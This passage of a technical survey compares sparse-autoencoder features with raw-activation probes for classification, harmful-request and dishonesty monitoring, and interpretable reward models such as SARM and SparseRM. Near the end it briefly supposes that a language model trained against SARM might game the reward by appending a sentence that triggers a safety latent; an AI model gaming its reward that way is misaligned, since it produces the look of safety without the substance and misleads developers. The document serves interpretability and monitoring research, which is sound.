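If an SAE recovered the concepts a network uses, training it twice should give the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of the small model Pythia 160M. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. An algorithm then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, and both directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the partner's.

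Only 42% of the latents were shared. With nine dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in each still had no match in the other eight. On Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries with 131,000 latents each shared 30%. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it.

Some latents without a match are still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865, above the average of 0.72. The closest latent in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. Shared latents had better scores on average, but a latent with a good score may not appear in another dictionary.

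The network is the same in these experiments, so the differences come from the dictionaries. A probe's score for a text also stays the same, but its split into named contributions changes with the seed. Word count and sentence count posed a similar problem, since their total for "length" was stable but its division between them was not. Some evidence suggests that totals are more stable here too. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that groups of latents from different seeds largely cover the same space even when the individual latents differ.

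The overlap between dictionaries also depends on how they are trained. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with the L1 penalty than with TopK, and earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller L1 dictionaries reported that over 90% of latents were shared. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but not a complete list of what the network uses.

### Good labels from untrained networks

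Heap and colleagues tested the label scores by training SAEs on networks with random parameters. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the learned parameters with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. In other versions, they kept the learned word embeddings or used the networks as they were before training. As a control, they gave a trained network a new random vector each time a token appeared. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 latents from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing.

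The control scored close to chance, as expected. But in the largest model, labels from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained one. The gap was wider in small models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that label scores distinguished a trained one-layer network from a random one.

Most latents in the random networks responded to one token or a few, while those in the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. A latent that responds to a single word is easy to label and score. Even a random network turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find such latents in a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues suspect that random networks preserve or even increase a sparse structure that language already has, but they leave the cause open.

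Their result is a problem for anyone who uses high label scores as proof that a dictionary has found what a network learned, though they don't claim that SAEs fail on trained networks. It matters less for someone who only wants readable inputs to a classifier, because "contains the word *often*" is a good feature whether or not a network had to learn it. But a word counter would provide the same feature with almost no computation.

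### Comparison with features computed from labels

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, compared latents with features whose meaning they had fixed in advance. They chose a task that researchers already understood well, in which GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". How the network solves this depends on which name occurs once, which occurs twice, and which comes first.

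For each possible value of these facts, such as "the repeated name is John", they averaged the activations over all sentences with that value and subtracted the overall average. This is close to the difference of means described earlier. To change one fact inside the network, they removed one of these supervised features and added another. The network's next word then matched the intended result more than 80% of the time.

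An easier version of this test let an algorithm pick the latents that worked best for each sentence, regardless of their labels. In SAEs trained on sentences from the task, editing up to six latents could change the order of the names, but could only slightly change the name that occurs once. SAEs trained on general web text often needed 32 or more edits for a noticeable effect, and did no better than SAEs trained on the task with their directions fixed at random values.

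Labeling the latents seemed to work much better than using them to make edits. Many latents in both kinds of SAE matched a fact about the sentence with a high F1 score, and in the SAEs trained on the task, the well-matched latents contained much of the information the network needed. So a latent can have an accurate label and still be a poor way to change the concept that the label describes.

Makelov and colleagues also found a concept that the dictionary mostly left out. In one part of the network, both names affected the answer about equally, but the SAEs found many latents for the name that occurs once and few for the repeated name. The directions for the name that occurs once were slightly larger, and when the researchers shrank them in the activations, more latents for the repeated name appeared. The researchers call this occlusion. If a probe relied on the repeated name here, that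 name's contribution would be spread over other latents or end up in the part the dictionary misses, w·e. For a fact with only two values, the SAEs instead learned many latents without a clear meaning.

These were early SAEs, and the researchers did not tune them exhaustively. Makelov's follow-up later that year, *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, reports better results on the same task.

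### Very large activations

The outlier coordinates described earlier also affect dictionaries. Delisle and Tan studied ten language models and found that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layer lay along a single direction, mostly because of such outliers.

This makes reconstructions look better than they are. Suppose 99% of the variance lies along one direction, which the SAE reconstructs perfectly, and the SAE misses 0.3% of the total variance. All of that is in the remaining 1%, so the SAE misses 30% of everything else. In general:

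share missed outside the direction ≈ share missed overall / (1 − the direction's share of the variance)

Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction. Most of the concepts that people want to name are probably outside that direction.

The outliers also distort which latents seem important. Delisle and Tan measured a latent's importance by setting it to zero and recording how much worse the language model became. In five of the models, the 50 most important latents were less stable across seeds than random ones. On average, between 43.5 and 48 of them had no match in another dictionary, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random latents.

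The toy dictionary shows how this can happen. It can reconstruct (2, 0) with strengths of 2, 0 and 0, or with 3, 1 and 1. An L1 penalty favours the first solution, but a TopK SAE that allows three active latents scores both equally, so the random starting weights can decide between them. Removing any one latent from the second solution does a lot of damage because the others no longer cancel out. The two solutions also give different readings of the apology probe, with a single contribution of +4 in the first and contributions of +6, −1 and −1 in the second.

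Delisle and Tan confirmed this explanation by adding an L1 penalty to a TopK SAE for GPT-2. The share of the top 50 latents with a match rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%. As a simpler repair, they propose removing the main direction from the activations before training the SAE and adding it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing dictionary, one can ignore the latents that partly point along the main direction (at most 4% of those in use) and rank the rest.

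The repair made labels more accurate for some models but not all. For the 100 most important latents in Pythia 1.4B, the labels' average AUC rose from 0.551 to 0.732 when one language model wrote the labels and another scored them, and from 0.669 to 0.743 when the two swapped roles. Scores fell for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

Large activations do not cause all the other problems. After the repair, two dictionaries still shared only 44% to 68% of their latents overall. The top latents of the two Gemma models were stable even without the repair, and the misleading reconstruction scores barely affected the published Gemma dictionaries, in which Chanin and colleagues found absorption.

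### How far to trust a label

People define an engineered feature before computing its values, so they can check each value against the definition. A latent's label is a guess, made after the values are computed, at what its strongest activations have in common. If the label did well on passages the labeller had not seen, readers can usually take a strong activation as evidence that the labelled concept is present. An activation of zero is much weaker evidence that the concept is absent, since a more specific latent may have absorbed it or the dictionary may never have learned it.

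If a developer reads a probe through a dictionary and the latent labelled "flattery" contributes nothing to a high score, flattery may still have played a part. To rule it out, the developer would need to check the missed part, w·e, and any latents for particular flattering phrases. Repeating the analysis with a dictionary trained from another seed would show whether the result depends on one training run. The most direct check is to collect responses with and without flattery and count how many of the flattering ones the latent misses. But the developer could also train a flattery probe on those responses, and in the first-letter tests trained probes worked better than any single latent. A dictionary is therefore more useful when nobody knows in advance which concept to look for.

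## Do classifiers on sparse features predict as well as probes on raw activations?

Reading an existing probe through a dictionary leaves part of its score unexplained, because the SAE does not reconstruct the activations perfectly. Developers can avoid this by training a new linear head on the latents' strengths:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₘzₘ + b

Researchers call a linear classifier trained on sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents an SAE probe. Its score splits exactly into one contribution per latent, but the probe cannot use information in the activations that the SAE does not capture.

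An SAE computes its latents from the activations, so the latents cannot contain more information than the activations do, but they can make some of that information easier for a linear head to use. The toy network described earlier represents apologies, code and Korean with two activations. Suppose a classifier has to detect texts that contain any one of the three. The three directions add up to zero, so if the concepts are equally strong, a linear probe's values of w·h for the three texts also add up to zero. At least one of these values must then be zero or lower. A text with none of the concepts has a value of zero, so no linear probe on the activations can separate it from all three. A head on the latents can do so by adding up the three strengths, which gives 2 if one concept is present with strength 2, and 0 if none is.

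SAE probes might also learn less noise from a small dataset. A probe on 16 latents has 16 weights to fit, while a probe on raw activations often has thousands.

### Anthropic's first results

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well classifiers on sparse features separate harmful from harmless prompts related to bioweapons. The report is preliminary, and they asked readers to treat it like remarks at a lab meeting. They trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on several other sets, including one written by people. As inputs, they used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt (max pooling). They also trained the SAEs on extra biology text.

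On the synthetic prompts, the latents did about as well as the raw activations or slightly better. Their advantage was larger on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or rewritten in base64, a way of encoding data as plain characters. On these prompts, the SAE probe had an AUC of 0.96 and the raw probe 0.90. On the prompts written by people, however, the raw activations did slightly better. Bricken and colleagues suspect that the head overfitted to the synthetic prompts, because max pooling gives it about a hundred times as many active latents per prompt as the last token does.

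Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier on the reconstruction error alone, the part of the activations that the SAE had missed. It predicted about as well as classifiers trained on the latents or the full activations. The error therefore also contained relevant information. One possible cause is the shrinkage described earlier. If the SAE reconstructs an apology of strength 2 at only 1.9, the remaining 0.1 stays in the error, and a linear probe can make up for its small size with a large weight. They suggested this explanation but did not test it.

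The readable weights were more clearly useful for finding a fault in the training data. A latent for academic formatting had a large negative weight, so the classifier treated formatting instructions as evidence that a prompt was harmless. In three synthetic sets, the latent was active on 10% to 15% of the prompts, most of them harmless. Formatting did correlate with harmlessness in those sets, but it had nothing to do with harm. Formatting instructions misled both the SAE probe and the raw probe, so the raw probe had learned the same spurious correlation. When the researchers looked for weaknesses by inspecting the single activations with the largest weights, what they found misled the classifiers far less, as one would expect if single activations have no particular meaning.

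### A test on 113 datasets

A single task could favour either kind of feature by chance. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* therefore compared them on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether an athlete plays basketball, whether a tweet is happy, and whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each task, the researchers built SAE probes for Gemma 2 9B as follows:

1. Run the model on each text and save the last token's activations from one layer.
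2. Compute the strength of every latent.
3. Subtract each latent's average strength on the negative examples from its average on the positive ones.
4. Keep the 16 or 128 latents with the largest differences, ignoring the sign.
5. Fit a logistic regression to them with an L1 penalty.

The researchers also trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations, including logistic regression, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. To measure how much SAE probes add to these five methods, they first picked the method with the highest AUC on validation data for each dataset and recorded its AUC on test data. They then repeated this with SAE probes among the candidates and compared the two test results.

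Suppose an SAE probe has a validation AUC of 0.91 and a test AUC of 0.86, while the best method on raw activations has 0.90 and 0.88. If we choose the method with the highest validation AUC, adding the SAE probe to the candidates lowers the test AUC by 0.02. Choosing by test AUC would hide this drop.

With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC fell slightly. The researchers had expected this, since an SAE loses some information and a large dataset leaves little need for a simpler set of features. They hoped for better results under four harder conditions:

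| Condition | What the researchers changed | Average effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | Between 2 and 1,024 training examples | No improvement |
| Class imbalance | Positive examples made up 5% to 95% of the data | No improvement |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels were flipped | No improvement |
| Covariate shift | Test texts differed from training texts, for example by being in another language | Worse than logistic regression |

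Under label noise and covariate shift, the validation data would have been a poor guide to the test data, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. SAE probes won on some datasets, and in some settings the procedure selected them for as many as 40 datasets, but the gains did not outweigh the losses. The main results were similar for Llama 3.1 8B. Among eight SAE designs published between 2023 and 2024, newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

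Probes were more accurate when they used more latents and when the SAE allowed more latents to be active at once, but both changes give a person more to read.

In a more recent comparison on eight text-classification datasets, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports an average score of 92.21 for raw activations, which SAE latents did not exceed. A different method, which finds the best feature strengths for each text separately instead of using an encoder, reached 92.38. The difference is tiny, but it suggests that sparse features need not be less accurate.

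### How pooling changed the result

The 113-dataset comparison used only the last token's latents, whereas Bricken and colleagues pooled latents over the whole prompt. To see whether this explained the different results, the researchers repeated part of their test on 60 datasets with max pooling. SAE probes beat the raw methods on only 2.2% of datasets when both used the last token, but on 19.6% with pooled latents.

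That comparison favoured the SAE probes because they could use every token, while the raw probes still saw only one. But max pooling is a poor way to give raw probes access to every token. In the toy network, suppose a text contains an apology with activations (2, 0) and some code with activations (−1, 1.73). Taking the highest value of each activation gives (2, 1.73). Adding a Korean word with activations (−1, −1.73) leaves this result unchanged, so no classifier on the pooled activations could detect the Korean. The highest strengths of the three latents do change, from (2, 2, 0) to (2, 2, 2).

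The researchers therefore trained raw probes that learn which tokens matter:

score = a₁(v·h₁) + a₂(v·h₂) + … + aₙ(v·hₙ)
aⱼ = e^(q·hⱼ) / (e^(q·h₁) + e^(q·h₂) + … + e^(q·hₙ))

The vector v works like an ordinary probe's weights, and the vector q determines how much each token counts. If q·h is 6 for one token and 0 for the other 99, that token gets 80% of the total weight, while a plain average would give it 1%. Adding this weighting, called attention pooling, to the raw methods lowered the SAE probes' win rate to 8.7%, or about five of the 60 datasets.

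More than half of the apparent advantage therefore came from comparing pooled latents with unpooled activations. Pooling may also explain part of Anthropic's result, since Bricken and colleagues compared latents with last-token and max-pooled activations. They suggested that attention pooling might improve both kinds of feature but did not try it.

### What the latents revealed about the data

Even if SAE probes are rarely more accurate, their named inputs might help a person understand a classifier's mistakes. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", a single latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations. The latent responded more strongly to the phrase in English than in any of 15 other languages.

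The researchers first tested whether irrelevant latents had misled the larger probe. They had a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their labels were to the task, and kept only the top one. This raised the AUC on French by just 0.024. Most of the problem was in the latent with the best-fitting label, "mentions of living rooms", so choosing latents by label could not solve it.

A wrong label can also hide the reason for a good result. On a task about whether a place is in Italy, one latent had an AUC of 0.989 and seemed to respond to Italian concepts, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone reading that label would have concluded that the probe relied on a strange shortcut.

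Other latents did reveal shortcuts. In a task that involved distinguishing ChatGPT's writing from people's, a latent that responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation had an AUC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts more often ended in a space. The researchers also found this problem with an ordinary probe by running it on 2.8 million tokens of general text, where it gave its highest scores to punctuation.

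A latent for ungrammatical text similarly revealed errors in CoLA, a widely used dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Many sentences that were labelled grammatical but activated the latent were in fact ungrammatical. Three language models then classified 1,000 sentences, and the majority classification differed from the label for 25% of them. Ordinary logistic regression could also find the mislabelled sentences. But on those sentences, the single latent was more accurate than a probe on 128 latents or a probe on raw activations, perhaps because it had fewer weights that could fit the errors.

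Subhash and Josh, the two lead researchers, write in a blog post that the problems were considerably easier to find with SAEs, partly because tools for looking up latents already existed. They also doubt that reading a raw probe's highest-scoring tokens would always work. If a classifier relies mostly on topic and only slightly on punctuation, its highest-scoring tokens will be topical words. In an SAE probe, punctuation appears as a separate contribution, even if it ranks second or third.

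Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a similar fault in 2025 while building a classifier for harmful requests. One of the best latents responded to question marks. The harmless examples included questions, whereas all the harmful ones were instructions. The researchers corrected this and other formatting differences before their main comparison, and the corrections also helped the raw probe. They think they might have found the faults without an SAE, given more time, but aren't sure.

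### Why the studies disagree

Two other studies from 2025 were more favourable to SAE probes. They are Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, and Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI, in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. Their methods differ from Google DeepMind's in several ways:

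| Study | Tasks | How it pooled the latents | Main raw baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallifant and colleagues | Jailbreaks, harmful prompts, toxic text | Added up each latent over all tokens, then turned the sum into 0 or 1 | Last token | Latents often better |
| Tillman and Mossing | Harassment, violence, wrong answers, film reviews | Highest strength in the text | Last token | Latents better on most tasks |
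| Smith and colleagues | Harmful intent, including jailbreaks | Highest strength, or one fixed token | Linear probe | Raw activations better, especially on new kinds of prompt |

Both studies with favourable results compared latents from the whole text with the raw activations of a single token. Tillman and Mossing also tried max pooling on raw activations, which made the probes worse, as the toy example suggests it would. Neither study used attention pooling as a baseline. Their results are good evidence that classifiers on pooled latents can outperform a simple last-token probe, but weak evidence that the improvement requires an SAE.

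*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, points out that Gallifant and colleagues and the 113-dataset study both examined pooling. Pooling therefore can't fully explain why their results differ. The survey agrees that the choice of baseline matters, but says that isolating its effect would require both studies to use the same model, data, latents and type of classifier.

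Gallifant and colleagues gave their classifier the whole dictionary of at least 16,000 latents instead of selecting 16 or 128. Their best general method set each latent to 1 if its activations over the text summed to more than 1, and to 0 otherwise. Each active latent then contributes exactly its weight, which is easy to calculate, but a person may still have to read a very long list. The classifiers reached macro-F1 scores above 0.8 and beat a bag-of-words baseline, which is much easier to inspect. In the 113-dataset study, reducing latents to 0 or 1 did not help significantly.

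#### Where the evidence is in a text

Pooling helps most when the evidence is spread through a text. It made little difference in Smith and colleagues' task, probably because Gemma's activations on the token that ends the user's message already contained information gathered from the message about the user's intent. Tillman and Mossing found that, on film reviews with few training examples, SAE probes on the last token could do better than pooled ones, which suggests that the other tokens mostly added noise.

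A developer can also prompt the model to combine the relevant information in a text before applying a probe. Tillman and Mossing added a question to the end of each text, such as whether it contained violence, and trained a probe on the raw activations at the final token. This method generally needed fewer labelled examples than SAE probes, and performed as well as they did when data was plentiful. It requires an additional run of the language model, although several questions can share most of the computation. Combining the question with an SAE brought little further benefit.

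Tillman and Mossing recommend SAE probes when this extra computation is impractical, provided that training the SAE is feasible. For harassment, just ten latents gave competitive results with the largest training set, so a useful SAE probe can sometimes use few enough latents for a person to read them all.

#### New kinds of text

Smith and colleagues had expected SAE probes to cope better with new prompts, because a probe that uses only a few latents should be less able to learn accidental patterns. They trained on about 4,000 prompts and tested on prompts from other sources with different jailbreaks. They also included harmless requests that looked dangerous, such as one to repeat an alarming text in capital letters.

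The raw probe had an AUC of 0.999 on the new prompts. A single latent could not fit even the training data well. About 20 latents together could, but they did worse on the new prompts. Further training the SAEs on conversations closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues measured how much information the SAE had lost by training a linear probe on its reconstruction of the activations. This probe's AUC was lower than that of a probe on the original activations by 0.0018 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on new ones. With the SAE adapted to conversations, the differences were 0.0024 and 0.039. Testing only on familiar kinds of prompt would therefore have missed most of the drop in AUC.

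This doesn't show that better SAEs would also fail. Harmful intent may depend on many concepts, or the dictionary may lack some that matter. The dictionary may also contain latents for the spurious patterns, in which case a short list of latents is no safer than a long one. Smith and colleagues think a mixture of these causes is likely, and they are no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a probe on raw activations when the text is of a new kind.

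Results across languages are mixed too. Tillman and Mossing trained harassment and violence classifiers on English texts, tested them on other languages, and found that SAE probes transferred less well than last-token raw probes. Gallifant and colleagues found that toxicity classifiers trained on English latents worked moderately well in other languages, but training in the target language worked better. Anthropic's result on translated and encoded prompts favors SAE features, but it comes from one subject and from an SAE trained on extra text about that subject. The "living room" latent shows how transfer can fail if an SAE learns a separate latent for one language.

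#### When positive examples are rare

Developers who monitor an AI system for rare misbehaviour may have thousands of harmless examples and only a handful of harmful ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested this situation in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* by detecting spam and dishonest answers with one to ten positive examples.

Using all the available negative examples, 1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty, worked better than using only as many negatives as positives. Across the five best probes, the average AUC rose by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gains almost disappeared. The advantage did not clearly carry over from spam emails to spam text messages. Because the averages combine different kinds of probe, they support using spare negative examples with any kind of feature, but they don't show that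 latents are better.

The study used 1,024 latents per SAE probe, far more than a person could easily read. Tyagi and Heimersheim also warn about the usual way of selecting latents, which is by the difference in their average activation between positive and negative examples. This method ranks a latent that averages 10 on positive examples and 8 on negative ones above a latent that averages 1 and 0, even if the first varies so much that the second separates the classes better. Poor selection could therefore make SAE probes look worse than their latents are, particularly when a probe uses only a few.

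### Known and unknown concepts

These accuracy tests all start with a concept that someone has already chosen and labelled. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts nobody has specified. Developers who have labelled examples of harassment can train a probe to detect it, but if they want to know what makes people click on a headline, they have no single concept to train a probe on. An SAE gives them a list of candidates, such as protests or economic inequality, and they can check which ones predict clicks.

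An unknown concept in this sense may be a familiar one whose predictive value is unknown. For example, a researcher knows what surprise is but may not know in advance that it predicts clicks. Concept bottlenecks can't easily help discover this, because someone has to name the concepts before training.

Peng and colleagues use this distinction to reconcile the published results. The negative results include the 113-dataset study and a 500-concept benchmark by Wu and colleagues, on which logistic regression, direct prompting and two other methods beat SAEs. The positive results include finding what predicts clicks or a congressional speaker's party, and what a language model represents while it writes a poem.

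Peng and colleagues attribute the weak detection results to the information that an SAE loses. Smith and colleagues' test on reconstructed activations supports this explanation. But losing information doesn't necessarily make a classifier on latents predict worse, because latents can make the remaining information easier for a linear head to use. Peng and colleagues also don't rule out using SAEs for known concepts, and they cite newer methods with better results.

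The formatting, question-mark and punctuation latents all fit their argument, because nobody was looking for those cues. But a fair test would compare SAEs with other ways of finding unknown concepts. The researchers did this for the punctuation cue, which they also found with an ordinary probe. Another comparison could use a language model that reads examples from both classes and proposes differences. Independent comparisons would be especially useful because one of the paper's two main positive examples is earlier work led by Movva.

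Discovering concepts also depends on the latents' labels. Someone who trusted the label on the Italy latent would have wrongly concluded that researchers' names predict whether a place is in Italy. A candidate concept therefore needs checking on new texts, with a definition that people can apply without looking at the latent. Once it passes, developers can train an ordinary probe to detect it. If the concept is a spurious cue, they can correct the data and retrain the probe on raw activations, as Smith and colleagues did.

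## Can a reward model be read through sparse features?

Developers can also train a linear head on SAE latents to score answers by fitting its weights to comparisons between answers instead of yes-or-no labels. This requires only ordinary preference pairs, whereas ArmoRM's named features required ratings on 19 attributes, because the SAE supplies the features and a language model can label them afterwards.

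### How SARM works

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model of this kind, called SARM. They started from a Llama 3 language model with 8 billion parameters and proceeded as follows:

1. Run Llama on about a billion tokens of web text and save the activations at the last token of each sentence, from the layer halfway through the network.
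2. Train a TopK SAE on these activations.
3. Remove all the layers above the middle one and attach the SAE's encoder in their place.
4. Freeze the encoder, then train the remaining layers and a new linear head on about 80,000 preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

SARM computes the reward as a weighted sum of the latents' strengths at the last token of an answer. The researchers trained the SAE on the ends of sentences because they wanted latents for what a whole sentence does, not for single words. They put the encoder in the middle of the model to save computation. In a smaller version built from a 3-billion-parameter Llama with 28 layers, an encoder at layer 7 scored only 36.2 on RewardBench 2, while one at layer 14 scored 62.5 and one at layer 21 scored 64.2.

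The table shows how the larger version did on the same benchmark, which tests reward models on safety, factuality, maths and other areas.

| Reward model | Parameters | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| SARM | 4.3 billion | 73.6 |
| SARM, with an SAE trained on every token | 4.3 billion | 71.5 |
| SARM, with a randomly initialised encoder | 4.3 billion | 68.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B, a conventional reward model | 7.5 billion | 71.8 |
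| ArmoRM | 7.5 billion | 66.5 |

SARM's lead over the conventional model is weak evidence that sparse features improve a reward model. Zhang and colleagues took the other models' scores from a public leaderboard, so the training runs differ in more than the encoder. Skywork-Llama-8B also scored higher than SARM on safety (94.2 against 91.3) and factuality (69.7 against 68.5). A fairer test would be to train the same half of Llama on the same pairs with a plain linear head on its activations, which would show how much the encoder raises or lowers the scores.

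### What the latents respond to

After training, the researchers ran SARM on a different preference dataset, collected the passages that activated each latent, and had GPT-4o describe them. Four of their ten published examples are:

| Label | Weight | A passage that activates the latent |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.00080 | The final answer to a chemistry problem |
| Ethical considerations | +0.00071 | A warning not to request sensitive information by email |
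| Derogatory and offensive | −0.00083 | A joke about three nationalities in a bar |
| Harmful actions and advice | −0.00088 | Advice to delete the evidence of a hack |

In all ten examples, the weight has the sign that the latent's label suggests. But the researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often a latent's weight has an unexpected sign, as a suppressor variable's might. The sizes of the weights are also hard to interpret, because a latent's contribution depends on how strongly the latent activates, which the examples don't give.

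Some of the labels don't quite fit their passages. The latent for "ethical considerations" also activates on a closing line that invites the user to ask further questions. Because SARM scores an answer from its last token, the positive weight on this latent might partly reward a polite ending. The "general advice" latent (weight +0.00076) and the latent for calculations and programming share an example passage, a sentence about reusable code. Someone reading only the labels would probably not expect the same sentence to activate both.

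GPT-4o also rated how consistent each latent's passages were, but Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the labels predict a latent's activity on new passages. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, ran such a test on a SARM they had trained. A language model judged whether new examples matched each label, and the researchers correlated its judgements with how strongly the latent was active. The average correlation was 0.09, so the labels in that version barely predicted when a latent would be active. Wang and colleagues had only 36,000 training pairs and trained SARM once, so the original SARM's labels may be better.

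### How many terms make up one reward

Zhang and colleagues report that the SAE has 16 latents for every activation, and that the number of latents active at once is 3/64 of the number of activations. Since Llama 3 8B has 4,096 activations per token, the SAE has 65,536 latents, of which 192 are active for each answer.

One reward is therefore a sum of 192 contributions. If they were roughly equal, the ten largest would account for only 5% of the total. Explaining why SARM prefers one answer to another may require comparing up to 384 contributions, since the two answers can activate entirely different latents.

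Individual latents seem to have little influence on the outcome. In *Beyond Routing Weights*, Wang and colleagues took the answer pairs for which a given latent in their own SARM mattered most and removed that latent. This changed which answer the model preferred in 0.66% of the pairs on one dataset and 1.40% on another. The latent on its own matched the full model's choice in 64% and 68% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, so someone who looked only at the largest contribution would often misjudge which answer the model preferred.

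A shorter list of active latents might work almost as well, since the smaller SARM scored 62.5 with 144 active latents and 62.0 with 48. But 48 contributions are still a lot to read, and the limit on active latents can exclude relevant ones. If the latent for "harmful actions" ranks 193rd in an answer, it contributes nothing, and a sentence on an unrelated topic could have pushed it off the list.

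### Did training change what the latents mean?

The latents can change meaning even though the encoder is frozen, because Zhang and colleagues continued to train the layers below it. In the toy network described earlier, the encoder maps the activations (2, 0) to an apology of strength 2. Freezing the encoder fixes this mapping, but training can still change which texts produce those activations. If labellers preferred polite answers, the lower layers could learn to produce (2, 0) for any polite answer, and the latent would no longer detect apologies.

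The training loss contains only the preference term, so nothing discourages the latents from changing meaning. In this respect, SARM resembles a jointly trained concept bottleneck with zero penalty on concept errors. A randomly initialised encoder has no meaningful features at the start, yet the resulting reward model still beat ArmoRM by 1.9 points, so training must have made those features useful. This suggests that training can change the latents a lot, so a good benchmark score is not evidence that they kept their original meanings.

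GPT-4o wrote the labels after preference training, so they describe the latents as they now are. But each latent may correspond less cleanly to one concept than it did before, because the SAE learned to rebuild Llama's original activations from a few directions, and preference training changed those activations. Developers could check for a shift by running the same texts through the network before and after preference training and comparing which latents are active. Zhang and colleagues don't report such a comparison, though they list as a limitation that an SAE trained without labels may not find the concepts people want.

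### Raising the weight on a safety feature

The researchers also tested whether they could change SARM's preferences by editing a single weight. They looked for the latent whose activity best separated preferred from rejected answers in a safety dataset, then multiplied its weight by a constant c. If the latent's original weight is wᵢ and its strength is zᵢ, the new reward is:

new reward = old reward + (c − 1)wᵢzᵢ

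After the change, rewards rose clearly for safe answers to prompts about dangerous subjects. Rewards for all other answers, including unsafe answers to the same prompts, hardly changed.

The formula guarantees that an answer's reward changes only if the latent is active. The experiment showed that this latent was active mostly on safe answers to dangerous prompts, including prompts not used to select it. That is encouraging for a latent nobody trained on safety labels, but Zhang and colleagues show the result only as a shift in the distribution of rewards. They don't report how many rankings changed or whether the model made fewer mistakes.

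They also didn't train any language model against SARM. Gaebler and colleagues did train models after changing weights in the constitution-derived reward, and they found side effects that the names of the items had not suggested. Raising the weight on SARM's safety latent could likewise have effects that a comparison of fixed answers can't show. For example, a language model might learn to end every answer with whatever sentence activates the latent most strongly.

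### Selecting only the relevant directions

One way to avoid a shift in meaning is to leave the language model unchanged. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and SAEs published by other researchers. It counts how often each latent is active on preferred and on rejected answers, then keeps the 128 latents most skewed towards preferred answers and the 128 most skewed towards rejected ones.

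The reward doesn't use these latents' strengths. SparseRM instead multiplies the raw activations by each latent's direction:

pᵢ = fᵢ·h

The difference affects how the result can be interpreted. In the toy network, a text that contains only code has the activations (−1, 1.73). The latent for apologies has a strength of zero on this text, but the dot product of the activations with its direction, (1, 0), is −1. For the same reason, all 256 values are usually nonzero, and each mixes its own concept with others whose directions overlap.

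SparseRM then passes the 256 values through a small neural network with 512 hidden units. No feature has a single weight, so a person can see which directions the network uses but not what each one contributes to the reward. Liu and colleagues trained SparseRM on about 1,000 preference pairs per task, and it has less than 1% as many trainable parameters as the reward models they compared it with. With the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, it was more accurate than all of those models on questions about truthfulness and beat most of them on safety.

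SparseRM also filtered training data. A language model wrote pairs of answers, one meant to be better than the other, and SparseRM discarded the pairs in which the intended better answer scored lower. Training on the remaining pairs gave better results than training on all of them. This is a less demanding test than reinforcement learning because the language model never received a SparseRM score as its reward and so had little opportunity to exploit it.

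In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang and colleagues compared descriptions of features from SparseRM and SARM. The SparseRM samples included punctuation and formatting, names and titles, and programming structures. The SARM samples included direct answers to factual questions, step-by-step explanations, and irrelevant or invented responses. They attribute the difference to the SAEs, since SparseRM's learned from every token and SARM's only from the ends of sentences. A reward that responds to punctuation may predict preferences well but explains little about what people value in an answer. SARM's features look more relevant, although two of the five samples describe nearly the same thing, a structured step-by-step explanation. The split of a weight between two such similar features may be arbitrary, as with word count and sentence count.

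### Using sparse features to inspect a reward model and its data

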